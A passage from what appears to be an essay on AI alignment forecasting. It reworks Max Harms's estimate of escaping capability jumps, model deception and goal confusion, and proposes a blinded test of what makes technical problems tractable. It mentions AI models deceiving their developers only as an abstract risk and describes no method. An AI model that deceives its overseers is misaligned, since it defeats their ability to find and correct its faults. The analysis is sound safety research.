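| Any one | 99.97% |

Past cases suggest that a strong feature can often make up for a weak one. Cryptographers have determined opponents, but they also have precise definitions and a large computational advantage. Fermi's first reactor had no containment building, but he understood the reaction well enough to control it. But for Mars Observer, good physics and years of preparation did not make up for the lack of realistic tests and repairs.

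The design loop may explain why both patterns occur. Engineers need to complete every step, but they may have several ways to do each one, such as finding a fault by testing a product or by inspecting it. If each of the four steps has only one method, which works 70% of the time, the whole loop works 24% of the time (0.7^4). With two independent methods for each step, the chance rises to 69% ((1 − 0.3^2)^4). A missing feature therefore blocks the loop only if it removes the last workable method for some step.

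In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms reaches an estimate of about 11% by multiplying the chances that developers escape each danger: 75% for sudden jumps in ability, 50% for deception and 30% for confusion about the goal. Harms assumes that developers must escape every one.

Wentworth had listed five dangers, which Harms merged into three because he considered some of them, such as deception and the hiding of problems, variants of one another. If he had counted deception and confusion twice each, the same figures would have given 0.75 × 0.5² × 0.3², or less than 2%. A longer list of dangers makes success look less likely even if the added items repeat earlier ones.

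Multiplying Harms's three figures is correct only if the dangers are independent. If they are not, the overall chance could be anywhere from zero to 30%. The upper limit is 30% because that is the chance of escaping confusion. The overall chance would be zero if every attempt ran into at least one of the three dangers.

The dangers probably share causes. A sudden jump in ability would make a model better at deception, and a reliable way to read a model's internals would help against both deception and confusion. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy or very hard. If it is easy, the chances of escaping the three dangers are 95%, 80% and 55%, and if it is hard, they are 55%, 20% and 5%. These average to Harms's figures, but the chance of escaping all three is about 21%, nearly double his result.

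Dependence can also lower the chance. Developers have limited time, so work on deception may leave less for clarifying the goal, and training against visible deception may hide other faults. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. If one advance, such as better interpretability, would help against several dangers, the common causes seem stronger and 11% is somewhat too low for the three figures Harms chose. But those figures are guesses, and they matter more than the correction.

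### What a fair test would require

Researchers could test the predictors much better than anyone has so far. They would first choose problems by a rule instead of from memory. For example, they could take every technical obstacle that National Research Council reports described as severe between 1970 and 2000, including those that everyone has since forgotten.

One team would then score each problem's features using only documents from before the outcome, following written instructions so that different people gave similar scores. Because the scorers must not know what happened, the researchers could disguise names and dates and drop any problem that a scorer recognised. A language model trained only on texts from before the outcome could also do the scoring.

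A second team, without access to those scores, would judge the outcomes. It would need a definition of tractability fixed in advance, such as meeting the standard in the original report within 20 years at no more than twice the expected cost. It would also have to distinguish solved problems from dangers that never existed and uses that people gave up.

The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose people solve 70% of problems with a certain feature and 40% of those without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 40 problems of each kind. If they tested ten features at once, they would need a stricter standard to guard against the coincidences described earlier, which would raise the number to about 67 of each kind. They would need still more to separate the effects of features that usually occur together.

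The researchers should use half the sample to work out how much weight to give each feature, then forecast the outcomes in the other half. They could score each forecast by the square of its error, counting a solved problem as 1 and an unsolved one as 0, so that lower scores are better. If half the problems have the feature in the example, 55% of all problems get solved. Someone who forecasts 55% every time then averages 0.2475, and someone who uses the feature averages 0.225. Even a feature that raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points therefore improves individual forecasts only modestly.

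Such a test could check a claim from Harms's exchange with his critics. He asks whether many fields make progress despite having problems like those of alignment. One reply is that they do so mainly by avoiding such problems, for instance by selling to customers who can recognise a bad product, and that fields without any such check mostly stall or only appear to progress. A team could score each field on how well customers or other outsiders could recognise failure, then see whether the fields with low scores did worse.

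A sample cannot include the end of humanity, but it could include failures that the people involved could not undo, such as lost space probes and bankrupt companies. Researchers could also publish forecasts for problems that are still open, which would rule out hindsight, but they could have to wait decades for many of the outcomes.
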